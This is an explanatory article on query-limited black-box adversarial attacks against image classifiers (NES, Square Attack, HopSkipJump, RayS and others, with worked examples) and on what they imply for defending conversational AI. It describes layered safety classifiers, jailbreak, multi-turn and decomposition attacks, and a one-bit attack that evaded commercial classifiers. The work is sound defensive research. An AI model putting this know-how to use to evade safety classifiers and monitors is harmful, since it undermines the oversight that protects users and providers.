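# Lessons from query-limited black-box attacks on vision models for defending conversational AI

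## Black-box attacks, query budgets and conversational systems

In a black-box attack on a machine learning model, the attacker can send inputs to the model and see its outputs but cannot see its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Every customer of an online AI service has this kind of access. The attacker sends an input, reads the answer, changes the input a little and sends it again. Each input sent is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker has the resources to send or the defender allows.

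Researchers developed these attacks mostly on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023) brings together 59 methods from 2017 to 2023 in one benchmark. Chatbots and other conversational systems now face attacks that also work by sending queries and using the answers, and their operators are building defenses similar to those researchers tried earlier on image classifiers.

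### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and computes a probability for each of its categories, such as 0.93 for dog and 0.04 for wolf. A company that sells access to the classifier can give customers all these probabilities (the scores) or only the name of the most probable category (the label). The scores are much more useful to an attacker, because they show whether a small change to the picture has helped. If the change lowers "dog" from 0.93 to 0.91, an attacker who sees only the label can't detect the difference, because the label is still "dog".

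An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It dates the first effective method for producing them against neural networks to 2013, when two research groups found it independently. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reprints a well-known picture from one of those groups, showing a dog that a network labels an ostrich after a change no human viewer would notice.

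"Slightly" needs a definition, because otherwise an attacker could win by swapping the dog for a real ostrich. The perturbation bound is the largest change to the original image that still counts as a valid attack. With x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, researchers write it as

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is the bound and p selects the way of measuring the change. Two measures dominate. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in a space with very many dimensions.

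*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses a common setting, an L∞ bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, and the attacker may change every one. Changing them all by the full amount gives an L2 distance of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, when colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker with an L2 bound of 1.74 could instead make a very different change, such as switching three values from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone.

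The bound is a convention that makes attacks comparable, and attackers outside the laboratory have little reason to follow it. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images without any optimization. The convention still had a large effect on how defenses developed, because an attacker who must stay within ε of one picture and needs many tries will usually send many pictures that look almost the same.

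### White-box, query-based and transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradient, the direction of change in the input that increases the model's error fastest. A few steps in that direction are usually enough. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and has to find a workable direction by sending queries. Eykholt and colleagues measured the difference on 100 CIFAR-10 images under the 8/255 bound. Against an ordinary network, a white-box attack needed 6.7 queries on average, and a black-box attack that reads scores needed 63. Against a network trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, the averages were 21 and 72. Both attacks succeeded on every image against both networks, so this training increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent the attacks.

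Query-based black-box attacks divide according to what comes back from the model. A score-based attack reads the probabilities. It can track the margin between the correct category y and its nearest rival,

Δ = f(x′, y) − max f(x′, j), taken over all categories j other than y,

where f(x′, y) is the probability the model gives to y. The attacker keeps changes that shrink Δ and drops the others. Once Δ falls below zero, the rival category wins and the attack is over.

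A decision-based attack reads only the final label or, on a service that filters requests, the allow/block decision. Almost every small change to the image leaves the label the same, so the attacker rarely learns whether a change helped. The attacker therefore usually starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original picture, checking at each step that the classifier still errs. This takes more queries than an attack that can read the model's scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the number at up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, while NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Differences in attack, image size and perturbation bound (the limit on how much the image may change) probably explain most of that gap. Query counts are therefore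 hard to interpret unless the bound is reported with them.

Transfer attacks avoid the search on the target. The attacker takes a surrogate, another model for the same task whose weights are available, uses white-box methods to make an adversarial example for it, and submits that example to the target. This often works because models with the same task tend to learn overlapping boundaries between categories. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) cites an early case in which researchers prepared examples on several surrogates at once and had high success against Clarifai.com, a commercial image service. According to NIST, success depends on how fragile the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Zheng and colleagues found that examples transfer better between models that share a training strategy.

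Some attackers query the target beforehand and train the surrogate on its answers. Eykholt and colleagues describe security researchers who noticed that Proofpoint, an email security company, put its spam model's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. The researchers sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the results, and used the copy to design messages that got past the original. Attackers can also combine transfer and query-based methods. *SoK* (Suya, 2023), a review of how researchers test black-box attacks, added surrogate models to a weak query-based method and overturned the claim that a rival method was better. Pure transfer attacks are the harder case for a defender who monitors incoming queries, because the only query that arrives may be the finished adversarial example.

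### The layers of a conversational service

A conversational AI service runs on a large language model, which returns text instead of the category a classifier returns. The provider uses several safeguards to prevent harmful answers. OpenAI's safety statement *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection. Anthropic set out a similar plan in 2025 with real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls.

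The model itself is the innermost layer. It is trained to decline certain requests, and the attacker sees its full response, whether that is a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. This tells the attacker more than a label would, because the wording of a refusal can show which part of the request caused it and what milder version might pass. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the words in the answer, which are the closest equivalent to a classifier's scores. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) counts both the text and these probabilities as black-box access, but researchers often assume the attacker sees less. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks in conversation, the attacker sees only the text of the replies.

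Safety classifiers are separate models that check a conversational model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July, describes two tiers. A fast classifier flags messages related to biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk. A slower reasoning model then compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it is dangerous. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor the conversational model's internal activity while it writes and can interrupt the response for a second check. On a deliberately difficult test set, the tiered system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

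An attacker sees much less of this layer. In the design that *DoubtProbe* (2026) studies, the service holds the model's reply in a buffer until the check finishes and substitutes a refusal if the check fails, so an outsider may not know which layer produced the refusal. According to an OpenAI help page, a check on its services can cause a delay, with a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, and a block can produce the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI showed the classifiers' labels to its outside testers but noted that real attackers would not have them. This leaves an attacker with roughly one bit per query, allowed or blocked, which is the setting of a decision-based attack.

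*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that defeated both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5, using only one bit of information per query: whether the classifier flagged it. The attack also triggered a large number of flags, which can lead to penalties, and the researchers concluded that defenders should examine queries in batches as well as individually.

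Providers can penalise users at the outermost layer of defence by slowing, restricting or closing accounts in response to a pattern of use. Users see the effects but not the thresholds that trigger them. After many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sends, whatever the subject. For accounts it considers higher risk, it also has the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests. A conversational service can therefore become harder to attack while an attack is under way, unlike the classifier in the usual image experiment, which treats the ten-thousandth query exactly as it treated the first.

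### Jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and decomposition

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that makes a language model give an answer it is meant to refuse. A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages in one conversation. The early messages may be harmless and build context, and the attacker can adjust each new message to the last reply. A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, stress that decomposition is distinctive because no single answer has to break any rule. A perfect judge of individual requests would therefore let all of them through.

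Attacks differ in how much a defender must see to notice them. An ordinary jailbreak can be visible in one message. A multi-turn attack may become visible only in the full conversation, and a task split over separate sessions may be visible only to a monitor that can link them. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes monitors that look at a single turn, at a whole session, or across sessions.

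Query budgets also need more careful counting for conversational systems than for image models. Li and colleagues limit an attack to N turns and let the attacker hold several conversations in parallel, so ten turns in each of five conversations make 50 queries. A tester may instead count whole attempts. In the multi-turn tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model facing a budget of n attempts passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a severe standard, because a model that gave unsafe help in 1% of attempts would, if the attempts were independent, fail at least once in 63% of runs of 100 attempts. In experiments by Li and colleagues, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the conversation than on matched increases in its length or in the number of queries.

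Jailbreaks have no perturbation bound, because a prompt doesn't have to stay close to an original input as an adversarial image does. Two prompts can share hardly any words and still be requests for the same thing, so an attacker can rewrite a request completely as long as the answer is still useful.

### From the image cycle to language models

Between 2017 and 2023, research on image classifiers moved from black-box attacks to a defense against them, and then to attacks on that defense. *Blacklight* (2020) noted that even the most efficient black-box attacks sent thousands of queries per adversarial example, nearly all close to the same harmless image. This pattern made possible a stateful defense, which judges each query together with earlier ones. In 2023, other researchers published an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against a particular defense, that targeted detectors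 of this kind. Earlier defenses had fared no better. NIST lists one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 defenses.

Work on monitoring language models has begun to follow the same pattern, but faster. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) includes a monitor that reads a user's most recent messages, an attack that uses harmless filler to push the harmful ones out of view, and a second monitor that retains the most suspicious messages instead. In April 2026, *TwinGate* presented a defense against decomposition in traffic that the service cannot trace to particular users. By August, Sun and colleagues had proved a limit on what any such monitor can do when accounts cannot be linked.

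Researchers compare such systems by their attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, and their false positive rate, which is the share of harmless queries that a defense flags. A defender can always lower one rate by letting the other rise, so researchers need to report both.

Researchers still disagree about how much the image results prove about deployed services. NIST concludes that new defenses must be tested against strong adaptive attacks before anyone relies on them. Eykholt and colleagues accept that adaptive attackers exist but object to the conditions under which so many defenses failed, because experiments commonly let the attacker query without limit and gave the defender no chance to notice, slow down or ban anyone. Providers of conversational AI can do all three. The open questions are which of the vision results still hold when the defender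 can use these measures, and whether the new monitors will fail as the image detectors did.

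## Attacks that use the classifier's scores

An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can imitate the white-box method without the weights. The attacker queries the classifier with one colour value raised slightly, then with it lowered, and uses the difference between the two scores to work out the slope for that value. But an image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier attacks that estimated gradients. The paper also measures how well attacks work when the attacker gets less than the full scores, so it is a good test of how much the scores matter.

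### Estimating a gradient with NES

Their method is natural evolution strategies (NES), an older technique for improving the output of a function that one can evaluate but not differentiate. The attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker wants the classifier to choose one particular wrong category. The goal is to raise F(x), the probability the classifier gives to that category for image x.

First the attacker draws a random direction u, which is a list of Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers, one for each colour value. The attacker adds a small multiple of it, σu, to the image and queries the result, then subtracts the same multiple and queries again. If the first score is higher, u points at least partly uphill, and the attacker weights it by the difference between the scores. If the second score is higher, the weight is negative, which turns the direction around. After n such pairs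 the attacker averages the weighted directions:

g = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n

For small σ, the bracket is roughly 2σ times the slope of F along uᵢ. Each term is then a direction multiplied by its own slope, and the average of many such terms approaches the true gradient. The attacker now takes a step:

x_new = clip(x + η × sign(g))

Here η is the step size, and sign(g) keeps only the sign of each entry in g. The clip operation projects the image back within the perturbation bound. If a colour value has moved more than ε from the original, clipping sets it to the nearest edge of the allowed range.

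An "image" with just two colour values is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the original be (0.50, 0.50), with ε = 0.05, σ = 0.01 and η = 0.02. Suppose that near this point the target's score is F = 0.20 + 2(x₁ − 0.5) − (x₂ − 0.5). The true gradient is then (2, −1), but the attacker doesn't know this and can only send queries. Two random directions give:

| Direction u | F(x + σu) | F(x − σu) | Difference | Difference × u |
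|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.215 | 0.185 | 0.030 | (0.030, 0.015) |
| (0.4, −1.2) | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.040 | (0.016, −0.048) |

The last column adds up to (0.046, −0.033). Dividing by 2nσ, which is 0.04, gives g = (1.15, −0.825). This differs greatly in size from (2, −1), but both signs are right, and the step uses only the signs. The image moves to (0.52, 0.48) and the target's score rises from 0.20 to 0.26. If the next two estimates have the same signs, the second step reaches (0.54, 0.46) and the third would reach (0.56, 0.44), which is outside the bound. Clipping then moves the image to (0.55, 0.45), where the score is 0.35 and the attacker has used twelve queries in total.

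On real images, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries to estimate each gradient. Sampling so few random directions gives a very crude estimate in a space of 268,203 dimensions, but a long series of crude steps takes far fewer queries than one exact step. The queries for each estimate are also nearly identical images, the pattern that stateful defenses are designed to detect.

### What the attacker loses with less feedback

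Ilyas and colleagues tested three settings that they considered closer to commercial services than unlimited access to every score. They attacked Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 1,000 random images (100 in the hardest setting), picked a random target category for each, and limited the L∞ change to 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Attack success rate | Median queries |
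|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

With all scores, at 50 queries per gradient, the median comes to 231 steps.

In the second setting, the classifier reports scores only for its top categories, which don't include the target when the attacker submits the original picture. The attacker therefore starts from a picture of the target, such as a photo of a dog, and moves it towards the original in stages. As the allowed distance from the original shrinks, the attacker uses NES to keep "dog" at the top of the list.

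An attacker who sees only labels has to estimate the score. The attacker adds random noise to an image 50 times and records how often the classifier still returns the target label. An image far inside the "dog" region will keep its label under most of the noise, and one near the edge will often lose it, so the share of noisy copies that keep the label can stand in for the missing probability. Each measurement then takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for nearly all of the rise from 49,624 queries to 2.7 million.

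At the time, Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the three median attacks would have cost about $22, $113 and $6,500.

The researchers then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. It was harder to attack than the laboratory network because Google did not publish the list of categories, the service returned a varying number of labels, and its confidence scores did not add up to one. Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of skiers, for which the service returned labels such as "skiing" but never "dog", and chose "dog" as the target. Using the partial-score method and a looser bound of 0.1, they produced a picture that still looked like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. A test on one photograph gives no success rate, but it showed that an incomplete list of uncalibrated scores was enough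 for a targeted attack on a commercial product. In the earlier transfer attack on Clarifai, only 18% of the targeted examples worked.

### Square Attack

NES still uses most of its queries to estimate the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) instead uses random search, a method from the 1960s that needs no gradient. The attacker makes a random change to the image, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if it shrinks the margin Δ over the nearest rival category.

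The attack is efficient because its random changes always keep nearly every colour value at the limit of the perturbation bound. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by the full ε in every colour channel. It then picks squares at random positions and sets all the values in each square to +ε or −ε from the original, with one sign for each colour channel. The squares cover 5% of the image at first and shrink on a fixed schedule.

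The squares suit convolutional networks, which pass small square filters over the picture. Of all shapes with a given area, a square contains the largest number of complete filter positions, so changing a square disturbs the first layer more than changing the same number of scattered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each choice on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network. The attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs. Using one sign per colour channel reduced that to 339, and arranging the pixels in squares as well reduced it to 73. Replacing the stripes with a random starting pattern raised the average to 91.

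They compared the attack with earlier ones at an L∞ bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Bandits, a successor to NES, reuses earlier gradient estimates and assumes that neighbouring pixels need similar changes. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient entry, flipping large blocks of signs first and then smaller ones. The table gives average queries, with success rates in brackets.

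| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (96.6%) | 727 (98.6%) | 394 (98.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (99.0%) | 129 (99.9%) | 95 (99.7%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (99.7%) | 73 (100%) | 31 (100%) |

On VGG-16 the median for Square Attack was a single query, because the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

These averages count only successful attacks, which can favour a method that fails on the difficult images. Under an L2 bound on Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and another attack, SimBA, averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where all the tested attacks succeeded, Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA 647.

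An attack that doesn't use gradients also exposes defenses that only make gradients useless. On one network trained to recognise handwritten digits, a white-box attack restarted 100 times left 36.0% of the images correctly classified. Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and no access to the weights, left 2.4%.

### Feedback and prior knowledge

Much of the gap between Square Attack's low query counts and the NES attack's 11,550 arises because Square Attack's averages are for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compares the methods on one ResNet-50 with the same bound. NES averaged 1,406 queries, Bandits 428, SignHunter 314 and Square Attack 74, and each succeeded on more than 99% of images. All four attacks read the same scores, so the 19-fold difference between NES and Square Attack must come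 from how they choose their queries. NES tries directions with no structure, Bandits assumes something about images, and Square Attack assumes more, about both images and networks.

This kind of knowledge can be narrow. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, moved six older attacks from pixels to the internal representation of a diffusion model, a generator that builds images by removing noise in steps. The pictures have to look natural but need not stay within a limit on pixel changes. With up to 720 queries per image, NES cut the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.6%, while Square Attack cut it only to 24.1%. Square-shaped changes apparently work less well on the generator's internal representation than on pixels.

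The same experiments compared attacks with and without access to scores. A score-based attack with 720 queries reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.3%, while a label-only attack with 7,200 queries left it at 45.2%. The lack of scores explains only part of this difference. The label-only attack produces images very close to the boundary between two categories, and the model classified many of them correctly once the researchers saved them in an ordinary 8-bit format. The label-only attack did better with 360 queries, which left accuracy at 37.9%.

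An attacker can also use a surrogate model's gradients to decide which queries to send to the target. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, Square Attack was still the best random-search method, but surrogate-guided attacks were better overall. Since 2022, surrogate-guided attacks have both raised success rates and lowered query counts, which most earlier methods did not do.

Any fixed query limit is a weak safeguard. A cap of 10,000 queries per image would have stopped more than half of the targeted NES attacks in 2018. Against the untargeted Square Attack, published the following year, the same cap stopped at most 0.3% of attacks under the L∞ bound.

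### Hiding, rounding and distorting the scores

A service could make attacks harder by no longer returning scores, but honest customers need them to judge when a prediction is likely to be wrong, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*. The same paper put the number of queries needed at dozens for score-based attacks and thousands for label-only attacks. Hiding the scores therefore forces attackers to make many more queries. It does not remove the adversarial examples, and in 2018 the label-only attack already succeeded on 90% of images. The 2.7 million queries it needed would have deterred many attackers, but only until someone found a label-only method that needed fewer.

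Rounding the scores protects the model less than hiding them. In the two-value example, rounding to one decimal place would hide the effect of the second direction, because 0.220 and 0.180 both become 0.2. But an attacker who made σ five times larger would get 0.3 and 0.1, and would see the effect again. Rounded scores still reveal the label, so a label-only attack works on them unchanged, and rounding can't force an attacker to use more queries than hiding the scores completely would.

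Chen, Huang and their co-workers proposed returning misleading scores instead. Their defense, AAA, divides the range of possible margins into short intervals and reverses the trend inside each one, so a change that helps the attack appears to hurt it. The label stays the same and the scores change only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a network with AAA still classified 80.59% of images correctly after 2,500 queries per image from Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defense.

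That result did not hold against attackers who knew about the defense. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, changed Square Attack so that it switches between lowering and raising the observed margin whenever it stops making progress. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% for the version of AAA meant to resist adaptive attacks, and from 79.9% to 17.5% for the simpler version. Dashtbani and colleagues used a similar approach on CIFAR-10 and raised the attack success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries rose from about 115 to 2,946.

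Three defenses from 2026 try to close this gap. Fu and colleagues break the relation between true and reported margins into many small jumps, so that neither direction is reliable. On the network where AAA had fallen to 41.5%, their defense kept 66.3% accuracy against the best of four attack tactics. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the network's raw outputs by a new random number for each query, which preserves the order of the categories but changes the probabilities. An attacker can send the same image ten times and average the answers. On CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate from 40% to 55% and the average number of queries from 47 to 5,164. The random factor also makes the reported confidence less accurate for all users, increasing its average error from 2.7 to about 4 percentage points.

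*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that returns false scores, computed to lead an attacker as far as possible from the true gradient. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99% to 31%. On an ImageNet network, the more successful of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30% of images against this defense, compared with 36% against random scaling and 41% against AAA. The defense also distorted the scores about twice as much as AAA did, which makes them less useful to customers who rely on them.

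All of these defenses leave the label unchanged so that honest users still get correct answers. An attacker can therefore ignore the scores and use only the label, and both Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't protect against this. Hiding or falsifying scores can at most force an attacker to make the extra queries that a label-only attack needs. A conversational service whose safety classifier returns only "allowed" or "blocked" already has that advantage, and its security against repeated queries depends on how many queries label-only attacks need.

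## Attacks that use only the classifier's decision

The label-only version of the NES attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries because it had to estimate scores that the classifier did not return. Another family of attacks searches for the point where the label changes, without estimating scores. It began with the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). By 2024 the best of these attacks needed only a few hundred queries to get a typical photograph misclassified, though causing any wrong label is easier than causing a specific one, as the targeted NES attack did.

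### The Boundary Attack

The decision boundary is the set of points in image space where the classifier's label changes, and an attacker who sees only labels has to search close to it. Like most label-only attacks, the Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original. If the attacker will accept any wrong label, they can find a starting image by drawing random noise until the classifier's label differs from the original. For a targeted attack, they can start from any picture in the target category.

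In each iteration, the attacker first moves sideways in a random direction, keeping the same distance from the original, and queries the result. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and queries again. The attacker undoes any move that restores the correct label. Up close, the boundary is almost flat, so about half of the sideways moves should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the attacker makes the moves shorter. The attack ends when even tiny steps towards the original fail.

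On ResNet-50, the attack's final images were about as close to the originals as those from the best white-box attacks. It needed an average of 1.2 million queries to produce them, while the white-box attack DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. An attacker who accepts a larger change to the image can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the classifier still labeled the picture a Dalmatian after about 10,000 queries, though a person would clearly see a cat.

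Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. Both were harder to fool than the laboratory networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

### Finding the boundary by binary search

Later attacks replaced much of the random walk with measurement. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, set out the blueprint that most of them share. The attacker picks a direction away from the original image, measures how far away the boundary is in that direction, looks for a change of direction that brings it closer, and repeats. In symbols, the attacker wants the direction d that minimises

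g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r·d) ≠ y

where x is the original image, y its correct label and f(·) the label the classifier returns. The attack succeeds once the change r·d fits within the perturbation bound.

Attackers usually measure g(d) with a binary search. Suppose the original image shows a dog, the starting image shows a cat, and the attacker blends the two. Position 0 is the unmixed dog image, and position 1 is the unmixed cat image. The label changes at 0.30, but the attacker doesn't know that.

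| Query | Position tested | Label returned | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | cat | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | dog | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | cat | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | cat | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | dog | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.296875 | dog | 0.296875 and 0.3125 |

Each query halves the interval, so the attacker can locate the boundary to within about 0.001 in ten queries. The attacker keeps the end of the interval that the classifier gets wrong. If the L2 distance between the two pictures is 60, then after six queries the attacker has a misclassified image at a distance of 0.3125 × 60 = 18.75 from the dog.

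One such search rarely finds a small enough perturbation. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the decision boundary on ResNet-50 when the first direction comes from a random image of another class. The median L∞ distance was 0.364, about seven times the common bound of 0.05. The rest of the attack looks for better directions, and the methods differ most in how they find them.

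### HopSkipJump: a gradient from yes/no answers

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright presented in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), gets more information from each query than the Boundary Attack does. The Boundary Attack discards any random move that restores the correct label, while HopSkipJump uses that move as evidence that the opposite direction leads deeper into the misclassified region.

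Let x_b be a point on the boundary, found by binary search. The attacker draws B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, moves a small distance δ along each one and queries the result. Write φ = +1 if the classifier gets that image wrong (or, in a targeted attack, gives it the target label) and φ = −1 otherwise. The estimate of the gradient's direction is

g = (1 / B) × Σ φ(x_b + δuᵢ) uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to B

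This works because the margin between the wrong label and the correct one is zero on the boundary. A small step δ in direction u changes the margin by roughly δ times the slope in that direction, so the returned label shows whether the slope is positive or negative. The attack then averages the directions, after reversing those without a positive slope.

Take an image with only two colour values, and suppose the margin rises fastest in the direction (2, −1). The attacker, who doesn't know this, tries three directions:

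| Direction u | Answer φ | φ × u |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | +1 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (−0.60, 0.80) | −1 | (0.60, −0.80) |
| (0.28, −0.96) | +1 | (0.28, −0.96) |

The average is (0.56, −0.39), which is about 8 degrees from the true direction. Three one-bit answers were enough because this example has only two dimensions. On real images, HopSkipJump uses 100 directions in the first round and more in each later one.

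The method fails if x_b is too far inside the misclassified region, because every answer is then +1 and the formula returns an average of random directions unrelated to the classifier. Even a very short distance can be too far. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values, and in so many dimensions a random step runs almost parallel to the boundary. A step of length δ typically moves the image only about δ/388 towards or away from the boundary. By Chen and colleagues' bound, if x_b is off the boundary by just 1% of δ, fewer than 3 in 10,000 random steps will cross it, so a batch of 100 queries would almost always return 100 identical answers.

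HopSkipJump deals with this in two ways. It runs the binary search to a fine tolerance, about 26 halvings for a photograph of this size under the L2 norm, and matches δ to that tolerance. It also subtracts the average answer from each φ before multiplying by u, which reduces the error when most of the answers are the same. If all the answers are the same, every term becomes zero, which is correct because the batch contains no information.

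After estimating a direction, the attacker steps that way from the boundary into the misclassified region. In round t, the attacker first tries a step of the current distance to the original divided by √t, then halves it until the label is wrong. Another binary search back towards the original then reaches the boundary at a closer point, if the estimate was good. Progress stops when the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, because no small change of direction brings the boundary closer. *PopSkipJump* (2021) later adapted the method to classifiers whose answers are partly random.

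Chen and colleagues compared the attacks against a ResNet-50 network, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median L2 distance between the altered photograph and the original after a fixed number of queries.

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
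| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 9.75 means a typical change of about 6 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale. HopSkipJump reached that distance in 1,000 queries, enough for only about five rounds. After 5,000 queries, its image was closer to the original than the Boundary Attack's was after 20,000.

### RayS: a search without gradients

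HopSkipJump was less successful under the L∞ norm. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) presents an attack designed for this case. White-box attacks under an L∞ bound mostly change each colour value by the full amount allowed, so RayS searches only directions made of +1s and −1s. The set of directions is then finite, although it has 2^150,528 members for a photograph, and the attacker no longer needs a gradient.

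RayS starts with a search direction that has +1 at every pixel. It flips the signs across the whole image, then in each half, each quarter and so on, because the best sign is usually the same for neighbouring pixels. The attacker tests each new direction with one query at the shortest distance to the boundary found so far. Suppose that distance is 0.20. If the classifier still labels the image correctly at 0.20, the boundary in this direction must be further away, and the attacker drops the direction. If the label is wrong, the attacker runs a binary search between 0 and 0.20.

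Chen and Gu tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs and a ResNet-50 network, with an L∞ bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. OPT (2019) and Sign-OPT (2020) also follow the blueprint. OPT estimates a gradient by measuring the distance to the boundary along many random directions, while Sign-OPT checks only whether each direction brings the boundary closer.

| Attack | Average queries | Median queries | Attack success rate |
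|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1,344.5 | 655.5 | 14.2% |
| Sign-OPT | 3,103.5 | 2,434 | 36.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 749.6 | 183 | 19.9% |
| RayS | 574 | 296 | 99.8% |

HopSkipJump has the lowest median in this table, at 183 queries, but it is a much weaker attack than RayS. The medians include only successful attacks, and HopSkipJump succeeded on only the easiest fifth of the images, while RayS succeeded on nearly all of them with a median of 296.

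### Where query counts stand

According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later work cut that number by one to three orders of magnitude. *Sign-OPT*, from the middle of that period, reports that earlier label-only methods typically needed more than 20,000 queries per example. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* saved queries by restricting the search to smooth, low-frequency changes.

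Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, found that RayS still measured distances more precisely than necessary. An attacker choosing between two directions needs to know only which one reaches the boundary sooner. ADBA tests both at the same distance. If only one image fools the classifier, its direction reaches the boundary sooner; otherwise the attacker tries another distance. At a well-chosen distance, each attempt has about an even chance of separating the two directions, so the attacker needs two attempts on average, or four queries. A binary search to a precision of 0.001 takes about ten queries.

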